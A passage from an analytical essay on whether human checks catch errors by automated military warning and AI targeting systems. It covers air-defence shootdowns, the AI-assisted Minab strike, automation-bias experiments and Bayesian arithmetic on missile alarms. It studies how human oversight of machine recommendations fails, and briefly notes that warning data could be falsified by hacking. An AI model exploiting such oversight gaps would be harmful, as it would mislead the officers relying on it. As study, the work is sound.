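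Another explanation, which *Machine Failing* takes from a reconstruction by Captain Kristen Ann Dotterway, is that a track number was reused. The Vincennes was following the airliner as track 4474. The computer apparently matched it with a track from another American ship, gave it that ship's number, 4131, and reassigned 4474 to a Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. When somebody on the Vincennes asked about 4474, the answer was about the Navy aircraft, which really was descending.

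If that is what happened, the crew believed the machine, which gave them accurate information about a different aircraft, and it would be misleading to call the case algorithm aversion. The reconstruction is not certain, and expectation may have made the crew slow to notice the contradiction. But the finding that "Aegis worked correctly" is a weaker defence than it sounds, because its users could easily form a false belief.

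The inquiry did not look for this kind of fault. According to *Machine Failing*, the Fogarty report refers to the ship's captain more than 70 times in 153 pages but never mentions RCA, the company that built Aegis.

### Similar machines, different doctrines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare the Patriot with Aegis because the two systems have similar capabilities. Operators of either can identify a track by hand or let the computer do it. Either system can recommend targets for people to engage, or engage them by itself while a person watches. But the Army and the Navy trained their crews to use them very differently.

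Army doctrine favoured the automatic settings, and training consisted largely of what an Army board called "rote drills". In at least one of the 2003 incidents, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and a person approved the wrong target. The Navy had several qualified sailors help identify each aircraft, even when the system could do it alone, and its training manuals warned that equipment might be faulty. The comparison is good evidence that an organisation can teach people to rely on a machine or to question it, with little change to the machine.

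A comparison of two services and a handful of accidents can't establish which doctrine is safer, because the services defend against different threats and the effect of doctrine can't be separated from their other differences. The Navy's approach has not prevented further mistakes. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* covers a more recent case, in which a Navy cruiser shot down one of the Navy's own fighters.

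Teaching crews to doubt a machine does not teach them to hold their fire. A Navy manual from 1991, three years after the Vincennes incident, warned that the identification friend or foe (IFF) equipment might be malfunctioning. It recommended sending aircraft to look at a contact that did not reply. But if time was short, it said, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy." A sailor following this advice could rightly doubt the IFF and still shoot down an airliner.

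### Korean Air Lines 007

The Soviet Union made its most notorious air defence mistake without a computer error. On September 1, 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines 007, a Boeing 747 flying from Anchorage to Seoul, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner had strayed far off course, over the Kamchatka Peninsula and then Sakhalin Island.

An American RC-135 reconnaissance aircraft had been flying near Kamchatka that night, and Soviet commanders assumed the intruder was that aircraft or another RC-135. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency for air travel, reopened its inquiry after Russia released the Soviet recordings. In 1993 it concluded the commanders had not made exhaustive efforts to identify the aircraft, although some doubt about its identity remained.

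Nearly two hours passed between the airliner's first entry into Soviet airspace and the attack, far longer than the Patriot or Vincennes crews had. However, fighters had failed to catch it over Kamchatka, and by the time one was in position near Sakhalin, the airliner was minutes from leaving Soviet airspace again. The commanders' duty was to stop intruders, and they treated the border as a deadline. If they had waited, the airliner would have escaped, which would have embarrassed them, but they would have had more time to identify it.

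The pilot, Gennadi Osipovich, was the only person who could see the aircraft. He radioed that its navigation lights were on, which was odd for a spy plane. Years later he told interviewers that he had also seen rows of windows and recognised a civilian type of aircraft, but had not told his controllers because they did not ask. His later accounts may not be reliable, but if this part is true, the people giving the orders never received the best evidence available that night.

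Stanislav Petrov rejected his satellite alarm less than four weeks later. He served in the same force, the Soviet Air Defence Forces, and worked under the same political tension. Leonard Perroots gave his advice in November. Nothing about the autumn of 1983 made people reliably cautious, so anyone who cites Petrov's and Perroots's decisions as evidence of what human judgment can do should also count this decision.

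People still make such mistakes without much help from machines. On March 2, 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. Air Data News' *Kuwaiti F/A-18 suspected in shootdown of three USAF F-15E jets over Kuwait* relays reports that a single Kuwaiti fighter pilot may have fired all three missiles. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses", which sounds more like the Patriot accidents.

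### AI-assisted targeting in Iran

The war with Iran is also the largest known test of people checking targets that AI helped to select. The main American system, the Maven Smart System, combines intelligence from many sources, uses computer vision to find possible targets and presents them to commanders. It is a decision-support system, so people are supposed to approve each strike.

O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month. A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds, though each check could have taken longer, because many people can work in parallel and planners had presumably prepared much of the list beforehand. But checking more targets carefully would have required more reviewers, and the main attraction of such software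 is that it needs fewer people. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note that before the war, 20 people in an Army unit using Maven had matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in Iraq.

Former officials told O'Connor that the systems had largely worked as programmed, but that the people operating them may have been unable to keep up. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, said that militaries mainly use such systems to generate as many potentially valuable targets as possible. Under that goal, a reviewer gets little credit for rejecting targets.

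On February 28, the first day of the war, a strike hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Agahi reports more than 150 deaths, including at least 123 children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths. It also found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

There are no published official findings on what role AI played. The Pentagon opened an investigation in March, but the results were still unpublished in late October. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of September, the American military had not formally accepted responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026).

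The most detailed account comes from Bloomberg, which in September cited officials involved in the internal review. *Bloomberg* (2026), a summary in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, lists outdated intelligence, satellite images that nobody had updated in time, and excessive trust in AI. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of the same report, adds staffing cuts. Its headline overstates the finding, since AI was one of several causes and the review is not a public Pentagon position. EconoTimes also cites Bloomberg as reporting that Maven recommended the school site as a target.

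The word "recommended" could mean that Maven found the site itself, or that it gave a high rank to an entry people had put in a database years before. Nobody has said publicly who approved the target, how long they spent on it, or whether they looked at a recent image. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but that person could still have relied too heavily on the AI.

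It is also unclear whether a slower process without AI would have spared the school. If the intelligence was out of date, an analyst could have made the same mistake from the same file. The argument against AI is that it may have removed the hours an analyst might have used to look for a newer image. The human check would then have failed much as it did with the Tornado, because a reviewer who compares a recommendation with the old data behind it will find that they agree.

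Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and, according to The Yeshiva World, is using more AI to verify intelligence. The added AI may well help if it searches for new evidence and flags old records. If it relies on the same records as Maven, it will add another approval step but little independent checking.

### What carries over to missile warning

These accidents were selected because they were failures, so they are little guide to how often crews fail. Patriot units in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, but the Defense Science Board estimated that they could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. Missile warning officers may be at least as good at dismissing ordinary false tracks. But with so many friendly aircraft over Iraq, even a very low error rate was not low enough to prevent mistakes, and a single mistaken nuclear launch would be far worse.

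Air defence crews also have a stronger reason to shoot than warning officers do. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them and might kill them within a minute if they did nothing. They had only their own radar and a radio relay through a neighbouring battery. An officer at a warning centre only passes on a judgment to other people, some of whom have their own connection to the sensors, as the officers at Strategic Air Command did in 1979. The nuclear system is safer in this respect, as long as those connections stay separate.

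The resemblance is closer near the end of the chain, where a president considering launch on warning would face a choice much like the Patriot crew's, because silo-based missiles may be destroyed if they stay in the ground. Holding fire a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado. Waiting could also prevent a mistaken nuclear launch if the president can safely wait, but launching on warning gives up that chance.

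The F/A-18 shootdown shows that preparatory steps can be dangerous. The director thought that making the launchers ready was a cautious step before deciding whether to fire. Raising a nuclear alert can seem equally cautious, as when bomber crews started their engines during the false alarms of 1980. The parallel is not exact, because no American nuclear weapon is known to fire automatically once its crew is ready. But an alert can change what the other side does, and the person ordering it may not know how that side's forces are set to respond.

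Minab is more relevant to indications and warning, which depends on stored intelligence about bases, units and habits, than to tracking missiles in flight, which sensors detect live. In 1983, American analysts recorded Soviet units as normal when they had no information about them. Software that treats an old record as a current fact would make a similar mistake. An officer in Perroots's position could not correct it by thinking harder about the summary, because he would need to know how old the information was and have time to ask for something newer.

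## How often do people follow wrong machine advice in experiments?

Experimenters, unlike accident investigators, decide in advance when the machine will be wrong, so they can measure how often people catch its mistakes. In their studies, people have followed from less than a tenth of the wrong advice to nearly all of it. Much of that variation comes from differences in what people could check, how well they knew the task and how the researchers counted.

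### Silent alerts and a false engine fire

The psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits during the 1990s. In their best-known experiment, published with Mark Burdick of NASA in 1999, 80 students flew a simple simulated aircraft. Each student followed a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Skitka explains in *Automation*, a report to NASA, that the researchers warned these students that the aid could fail and told them that the gauges and map were always accurate.

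The aid gave no prompt during six of the 100 events. Students who had the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41 percent), while students without it missed 0.18 (3 percent). These misses were omission errors. On six other occasions, the aid prompted an action that the instruments contradicted. Students with the aid made a commission error by taking that action an average of 3.92 times (about 65 percent).

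Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for the students without it. The experiment therefore doesn't support switching such aids off, though it suggests that people who have one become much worse at the part of the job it usually does for them.

Skitka also tested why people follow wrong prompts. They might see the contradictory instruments and trust the computer more, or they might never look at the instruments. In a written scenario, 70 students imagined flying a plane whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges showed the other engine failing. The researchers told the students how reliable each source was, and varied the figures. The students mostly followed whichever source was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that commission errors happen mainly because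 people don't check.

In another of Skitka's experiments, two-person crews followed wrong prompts and missed events about as often as people working alone, although the co-pilots were also doing multiplication problems and so weren't monitoring full-time. Telling students that they must verify every prompt made no significant difference, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to the prompts. Explaining the two kinds of error beforehand cut the average number of wrong prompts that students followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but had no effect on the events they missed. Alberdi et al. (2009) argue more generally that training does not address every cause of omission errors, and that calling them "over-reliance" can lead organisations to choose the wrong remedy.

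Professional pilots did no better in a simulator study of flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, in which the cockpit display showed a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded the pilots beforehand that five other indicators could confirm a fire, but almost all of them shut the engine down, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000). On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that leaving the engine running would have been safer.

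Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots were also likely to "remember" supporting cues that had never appeared. After a false alarm, an officer could therefore honestly tell investigators about a confirmation that did not exist. The researchers tried to make some pilots feel more accountable, with no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with.

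### Nine thousand amateur aircraft spotters

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a military task and a much larger sample. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether pictures of aircraft showed a friendly or an enemy plane. Participants learned to recognise the aircraft by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and part of the plane was hidden.

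After each answer, participants usually received advice that the researchers said came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers also said the adviser had either "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The advice was right about half the time, whatever the description, but participants did not know that.

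The main result was that people with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change an answer after AI advice. The chance of changing was 20 percent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 percent among those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their own competence. On this view, people with a little exposure to AI learn what it can do before they learn where it goes wrong.

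The curve is a weaker guide to automation bias than its name suggests, because it counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Its upper end is also based on few people, since only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Most participants could barely tell the aircraft apart, so they had little to lose by taking advice. On average they got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, and guessing would have got 2.5.

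The quality of the changes is better evidence that knowing about AI helps. Among people who had done poorly during practice, changes that followed AI advice were improvements only about half the time for those who knew little about AI, and nearly 70 percent of the time for those who knew a lot. That is a difference in judgment, though people with a background in AI probably differ from others in many other ways.

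Participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. They changed them more often for the AI than for the human only when both advisers were still in testing. So some apparent deference to machines is deference to any adviser that sounds qualified, and replacing the software with a person would not remove it.

The experiment also gives some evidence on time pressure. In the harder rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow a change suggested by the AI. But those rounds differed in both the time allowed and how much of the aircraft was visible, so the effect of time pressure alone is unknown.

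### West Point cadets

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues ran the same experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The main analysis used only the easier rounds with AI advice, because a careful participant could work out the right answer in those rounds.

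| | West Point cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Changed to the AI's wrong answer | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change when the AI was right | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Adjusted chance of following wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The 3.9 percent figure makes the cadets look harder to mislead than they were, because the 516 rounds it is based on must be nearly all the AI-advised rounds, including the half in which the advice was right and nobody could have been misled. Kahn and colleagues describe the 516 as rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but the totals suggest otherwise. Each cadet did five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so there should have been about 524 AI-advised rounds altogether.

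The adjusted estimates count only rounds with wrong advice, which removes that problem and makes them about twice as high. They also adjust for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals are 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians, so the gap between the groups is probably real.

Even these estimates probably understate how often people abandon a right answer because of the AI's advice, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer before the AI agreed with them and had nothing to change. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025), a study of how people respond to skewed AI advice, points out that nobody can infer reliance from cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. In the practice rounds, cadets were right 77 percent of the time and civilians 52 percent. If each group's first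 answers were as accurate in the real rounds, the AI's advice led cadets to abandon a right answer about 11 percent of the time and civilians about 35 percent. This is a rough calculation, since people may have done better or worse when they were timed.

The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. The study counts 229 rounds in which cadets rejected correct advice. About 258 of their 516 rounds should have had correct advice, and even if the cadets had been guessing, that advice would have contradicted them only about 130 times. Most of the 229 were almost certainly rounds in which the cadet gave the right answer, the AI agreed and the cadet kept the answer. The figures therefore don't support either the finding that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice or the finding that cadets and civilians are equally averse to algorithms.

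It is also unclear what aversion would mean here. Advice that is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin toss, so its accuracy is no reason to follow it. The cadets could not have known this, and being told that the system had been extensively tested would have encouraged them to expect better.

The comparison of commission errors holds up despite these objections and is encouraging for armies, but it doesn't establish that military training made the difference. The cadets were much better at recognising the aircraft, and a five-round practice score is a crude way to adjust for that. They were also more sceptical of AI. Civilians who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 27 percentage points, while slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed. The civilians came from nine countries and answered in 2022, three years before the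 cadets. Kahn and colleagues argue that the three-year gap doesn't matter because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology. But people's experience with AI grew a great deal in those years, and that experience is part of what the study was meant to compare.

The cadets were also students, most of them years away from any real command. They had nothing at stake, since they received a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. A little under half of those invited took part.

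The experiment with future officers did not test omission errors, which is its largest gap for early warning. In rounds without advice, participants gave one answer and moved on, so the researchers could not observe whether people who had got used to the AI stopped looking for themselves. Omission errors are the kind closest to the missed Soviet alert of November 1983, so the older experiment with 80 students remains more relevant to that failure.

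### Serving officers

Experienced personnel may behave differently from cadets. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, used a detailed replica of a military AI targeting system in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's blog post *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people fear. The aversion was strongest in scenarios with high collateral damage.

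This is probably the best evidence so far that trained people do not simply approve what a targeting program recommends. But rejecting a recommendation shows aversion to the machine only if the person doubts it more than its record warrants. An officer can believe the software has found a real target and still refuse to strike it because too many civilians would die, and the software's accuracy can't determine how many deaths are too many.

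The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI Enabled Decision Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices* also offers some evidence against blind trust. It describes realistic simulations of decisions to use lethal force, in which participants may have given the AI's information no weight. If so, the information could not have misled them or improved their decisions.

In surveys, senior officers have been cautious about military AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 to judge hypothetical AI systems for strategic decisions. The officers trusted a system more if humans kept some control, if its purpose was non-lethal, if it was precise and if international bodies oversaw it. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) also reported that service members questioned the merits of teaming with AI in a war against a major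 power.

These survey results show what officers think they would trust, not whether they would check a second source on a night shift. The pilots who shut down a healthy engine because of a single message said minutes later that one message isn't enough to rely on. There is also a risk if officers trust a system more because a person is in the loop, and that person trusts it because it has been approved for use. Each may be counting on the other to check it.

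### Do explanations help?

A natural response to unreliable advice is to have the machine explain its recommendations. *Black Box Warfare* found that explanations reduced algorithm aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. This helps when the advice is right, but an explanation can also make people more likely to believe wrong advice.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) tested how accurately people judged whether statements were true when given different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker, using items on which the model had low confidence. Showing people only the evidence the model had found raised their accuracy from 71.3 to 79.3 percent when the model's judgment was correct. When its judgment was incorrect, their accuracy was 61.5 percent without the evidence and 64.0 percent with it, which is not a meaningful difference. Showing more of the model's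 conclusions helped people more when the model was right but did more harm when it was wrong, so they were no more accurate overall.

An officer who sees the radar returns and infrared readings can judge them directly, but if the screen leads with a verdict and a 97 percent score, the officer mostly has to decide whether to trust the warning software. The Defense Innovation Unit wants a data-fusion program that would show both a confidence score and its reasoning. The experiment suggests that it will matter which of these comes first and how prominent each one is.

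*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar pattern on 122 questions where the model had little confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, people adopted its wrong answers more often than not, but their accuracy did not change significantly because many of them would have got a hard question wrong without any help. The problem did not appear when people worked on separate parts of a question without seeing the model's answer.

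People are also poor at telling a good explanation from a bad one. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions alongside AI. The best signs that an AI's answer was right were that it had understood the question and reasoned coherently, but the teams paid more attention to surface features such as quotations. Teams that were better at answering the questions were not reliably better at using the AI, so an expert in missiles may not be good at judging missile software.

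The teams otherwise did well. They missed 3.9 percent of the chances to benefit from correct advice, and the AI misled them in only 1.7 percent of the cases where they had started out right. But when one AI agreed with a team's wrong answer, the team passed up correct advice 64.5 percent of the time. That figure is worrying for anyone planning to use a second AI as independent confirmation, because people are quick to accept agreement and two programs trained on similar data will often agree because they make the same mistake.

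### Do more accurate machines make people less careful?

A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues, who cite the review, infer that greater accuracy increases automation bias. This is plausible, since people who rarely catch an error have little reason to keep looking for one. But consistency may matter more than average accuracy, because uneven performance keeps reminding users that the machine can fail.

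The 1999 experiment offers some support for this, since students who thought the aid's wrong instructions were more common followed fewer of them. But the cause could run the other way, because students who checked the gauges would also have noticed more of the aid's mistakes.

Later experiments support a narrower claim, that people rely more on a machine with a good reputation. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and in 4.6 percent when they described it as still in testing. The matched civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate under both descriptions, 11.7 and 11.4 percent. In the full sample of 9,000, people changed their answers slightly more often when the AI was described as well tested. But the advice was equally unreliable under both descriptions, so these experiments don't test what happens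 when a machine actually improves. The newer studies of AI assistants don't settle that question either, because they mostly vary what people see, not how accurate the system is over a long period.

Even if better machines make people less careful, the total number of mistakes can fall. Suppose a warning program improves from 90 to 99 percent accuracy, and its operators respond by accepting 60 percent of its errors instead of 30 percent. Uncaught errors still fall by four-fifths, from 3 in every 100 cases to 0.6. That is a very good trade for most work, but it looks worse where a single uncaught error could start a nuclear war, because the human check was there to catch the errors that remain.

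### One serious alarm in a career

These percentages cannot be applied to a warning centre. The students in 1999 dealt with 100 events in a little over an hour, and the aid failed a dozen times. A missile-warning officer routinely dismisses false tracks but may see only one alarm in a career that looks like a real attack, which is too few to learn from experience how often to believe such alarms.

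The result on omission errors probably applies best to missile warning, though it may understate the problem there. The students missed 41 percent of the unannounced events even though the aid failed repeatedly. An officer whose software has not missed a launch in ten years has far less reason to keep watching. Warning centres do have other people and other sensors, which the students lacked, but Skitka's results with two-person crews show that adding people does not necessarily improve monitoring.

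For a false alarm, the evidence is more mixed. In Skitka's written scenario, people given two conflicting sources chose sensibly between them. The officers who rejected the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 could similarly compare the warning with direct sensor data. The pilots also had other indicators, but they shut the engine down anyway. An engine fire calls for a quick, drilled response, so pilots may treat acting as the safe choice. Sending bomber crews to start their engines also looked like the safe choice in 1980, but a launch order does not. The Israeli experiments suggest that people become more reluctant to follow a machine as the potential harm to people increases. That reluctance would help during a false alarm but would be harmful in a real attack.

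Accountability and high stakes may make officers more careful than study volunteers, but probably not careful enough to solve the problem. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could consult an AI that was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, access to the AI nearly eliminated their willingness to say they didn't know. They answered more questions than people without AI but got fewer right, while their average confidence rose from about 30 to 76 out of 100. Rewarding accuracy made them consult the AI less and admit ignorance somewhat more often, though still far less often than people without it.

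This is uncomfortably close to the situation in Ramstein. When Perroots told Minter there was not enough evidence to raise the alert level, he suspended judgment and kept watching. An officer looking at a confident AI assessment might find that answer much harder to give, even if the assessment rested on the same thin intelligence.

Since an officer can't learn a system's reliability from serious alarms, most of what he believes about it will come from his own organisation. The cadets' responses suggest that military personnel take such information seriously, because they relied more on a system when told it was well tested. That would be reasonable if the description were true, but in the experiment it was false and the cadets had no way to find out. The Army had similarly oversold the Patriot to its crews before 2003. If an officer's training overstates a warning system's reliability, he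 will trust the system too much even if he follows the training exactly.

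## How much can a human check add when attacks are rare and minutes are few?

Even if an officer knows exactly how reliable a warning system is, deciding whether to believe its alarm also requires judging how likely an attack was before the alarm went off. No sensor can measure that likelihood. Judging it may be the most useful thing a person does in the warning chain, but a missile's flight time leaves only minutes to do it.

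### What an alarm is worth

Bayes' rule combines the reliability of an alarm with the chance of an attack. Let *p* be the chance of an attack in a given month, judged before any alarm. Let *d* be the chance that the system detects an attack if one happens, and *f* the chance that it raises a false alarm in a month without one. The chance that an alarm is real is then

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

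*Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* applies this reasoning to the sensors of the American nuclear command system and defines probability as a degree of belief. The probability of an attack can't be estimated from past frequency because there are no past nuclear missile attacks to count.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the system detects 99 percent of attacks and has a 1 percent chance of a false alarm in any month. The chance of an attack in a calm month is 1 in 10,000. A million calm months would then produce about 10,000 false alarms and 100 attacks, 99 of them detected. Only about 1 percent of the alarms would be real.

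In a severe crisis, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 50. The same alarm from the same sensors would then be real about 67 percent of the time. The whole difference comes from what people know about the political situation, because the screen shows the same thing as before.

This is why confidence in a sensor reading is a poor guide to action. According to War on the Rocks, the American option to launch under attack depends on sensor data that indicate a threat with "medium or high confidence". In a calm month, operators could have good reason for high confidence in their equipment, and 99 of every 100 alarms could still be false.

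*Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered from the Institute for Defense Analyses, reports that American analysts consider the international situation when they judge whether warning data are accurate. But it also found that the government paid less attention to this kind of knowledge than it had during the Cold War, when watch teams followed the daily routine of Soviet nuclear forces. Analysts who don't know an adversary's normal routine will find it hard to judge how unusual its current activity is.

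A wrong belief about politics affects how people judge an alarm as much as a right one does. If an officer thinks the month is calm during a crisis, he will put the chance that an alarm is real at 1 percent when it is actually two in three. The KGB's search for signs of a Western attack could have caused the opposite mistake. If its reports had persuaded a Soviet leader that the chance of an attack was 1 in 50 when it was 1 in 10,000, he would have mistaken a glitch for a probable attack.

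### A second sensor, or a second person

Suppose a second sensor of the same quality also raises an alarm in a calm month. If the two sensors are independent, both will give false alarms in the same month only 1 time in 10,000, which is as rare as an attack. There is therefore about a 50 percent chance that the attack is real.

If 20 percent of the first sensor's false alarms have a cause that also sets off the second sensor, and the rest coincide with the second's only by chance, double false alarms happen about once in 480 months instead of once in 10,000. The chance that a double alarm means a real attack then falls to about 4.5 percent.

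| Chance that an attack is real after | Calm month (1 in 10,000) | Crisis month (1 in 50) |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | 1% | 67% |
| Two independent alarms | 50% | 99.5% |
| Two alarms with 20% shared causes | 4.5% | 91% |

A modest amount of shared error therefore takes away most of the benefit of a second sensor in calm times, when nearly all alarms are false. The American rule of using sensors based on two physical principles, such as infrared and radar, removes one source of shared error, but not the errors that arise later in the computers and communication lines that carry both signals. Chambers and colleagues add that a third party might hack the warning system and insert false data, and a competent hacker would try to falsify the data from both sensors.

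In *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, Hayes (2026) examines a partly censored 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command and explains that the same infrared satellites and ground station served both the national warning system and a separate one that warned forces overseas of shorter-range missiles. If an officer received a launch report from each system, both might have come from the same satellite. The instruction also rated a type of sensor "green" if it covered at least 75 percent of the area from which a threat might come, so a launch from the uncovered part might get no second confirmation even when the rating was green. The equipment has probably changed since 2011, and the instruction may no longer be in force.

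The same arithmetic applies to a person who checks a machine. Suppose an officer examines each alarm himself, confirming 90 percent of real ones and wrongly confirming 10 percent of false ones. After a single machine alarm in a calm month, his confirmation raises the chance of an attack from 1 percent to about 8 percent. He also stops nine out of ten false alarms.

Suppose the officer agrees with the machine half the time without checking, and judges for himself the other half. He then stops 45 percent of the false alarms, and his confirmation raises the probability that an attack is under way to only 1.7 percent. Anyone further up the chain of command who assumes he always judges for himself will trust his confirmation far too much. Both he and an officer who always judges for himself count as a human in the loop, and their reports would not show the difference.

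Knowledge of politics can make an officer's judgment more independent, because it comes from outside the sensors. But if software has already used that knowledge, the officer may count it twice. Suppose a data-fusion program takes a crisis into account and correctly reports a 67 percent chance of an attack. An officer who thinks the figure comes from sensors alone might adjust it for the crisis again and, by the same arithmetic, arrive at about 99.8 percent. To avoid this, he would need to know what had gone into the figure.

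### The price of scepticism

An officer who rejects false alarms will also reject some real ones. The careful officer in the example misses 10 percent of the attacks that the machine detects. In calm months this tradeoff is very good, because he stops about 900 false alarms for every real attack he dismisses. In crisis months he stops only four or five false alarms per dismissed attack. He judges alarms the same way in both periods, but rejecting one is far more dangerous when an attack is likely.

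Rules about sensors involve the same trade-off. If officers report an attack only when both sensors agree, they will miss about 2 percent of attacks, compared with 1 percent using one sensor. If they accept a warning from either sensor, they will miss only 1 in 10,000 but will have nearly twice as many false alarms as with one. According to the 2011 instruction, which Hayes quotes, operators can adjust this balance, but the potential for false reports "can never be eliminated".

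American commanders have balanced speed against certainty differently for different missiles. Missiles fired at forces overseas arrive so quickly that theatre commanders adopted a policy of "assured" warning, which puts speed first and accepts more false reports. This is sensible when the response is to send soldiers to shelters. For an attack on the United States, where the response might be a nuclear launch, the instruction required warning that was both timely and "unambiguous", which is difficult to achieve.

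In peacetime, an operator of the theatre system had to take two separate actions, such as pressing a release button twice, to send out a missile report. In a crisis or a war, the site commander could reduce this to one. This change is defensible because alarms are then more likely to be real and minutes matter more, but it removes a human check when a false report could do the most harm. The rules also gave operators a reason to lean towards reporting, since a missed launch counted as a "mission failure" while a false report called for a cancellation message.

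Some specialists worry more about missed attacks. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that officials have come to assume any nuclear war would follow a slow build-up, and that this has produced a "lasting disdain for the surprise first strike" and complacent training. If that is right, operators start with too low an estimate of the chance of an attack. They would be too skeptical of an alarm that came when tensions were low, and an enemy who understood this would choose such a time to attack.

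How sceptical to be of an alarm also depends on what acting on it would lead to. A duty officer who reports a doubtful alarm starts a conference call, so he can reasonably report alarms that are probably false, provided he also reports his doubts. A president needs far more certainty before launching. Petrov hid his own doubts from his superiors in 1983, and so made a decision that a less certain report would have left to them.

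### Thirty minutes, or fifteen

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (Blum and Paté-Cornell, 2016) models an analyst who must choose between raising a warning now and waiting for better evidence. Waiting reduces the chance of a false alert but leaves the people receiving the warning less time to respond. In missile warning, the total time available is fixed at launch.

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Hays gives 15 to 30 minutes for intercontinental attacks and only minutes for some submarine-launched and hypersonic weapons.

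The end of the period is fixed too, because missiles in silos have to be well clear before the enemy's warheads arrive. A 1975 RAND report, later published by the National Security Archive, estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude "about seven minutes" after a president's decision. The Nuclear Threat Initiative allows only two minutes for the launch process, which presumably leaves out the climb. It allows 12 minutes for missiles on American submarines, but these don't have to be fired before the attack lands.

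The table subtracts the fixed steps from the flight time. The two minutes for detection are an assumption, and the six for assessment are roughly how long American officers took to dismiss the 1979 false alarm.

| Minutes | Land-based attack | Submarine attack |
|---|---|---|
| Flight time | 30 | 15 |
| Detection by satellite | −2 | −2 |
| Assessment and first conferences | −6 | −6 |
| Presidential order to high altitude | −7 | −7 |
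| Left for everything else | 15 | 0 |

In a land-based attack, "everything else" includes waiting for radar to confirm the launch, finding and perhaps waking the president, authenticating the order, and explaining the situation and the choices. Estimates of the president's own share are therefore much shorter than 15 minutes. The Congressional Research Service reports an estimate of less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and decide. Bruce Blair, the former launch officer, told The Japan Times (2017) that it would be ten minutes at most. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, estimates two or three minutes "at best". The estimates differ partly because Lewis counts only the time for weighing options, while the longer ones include the briefing.

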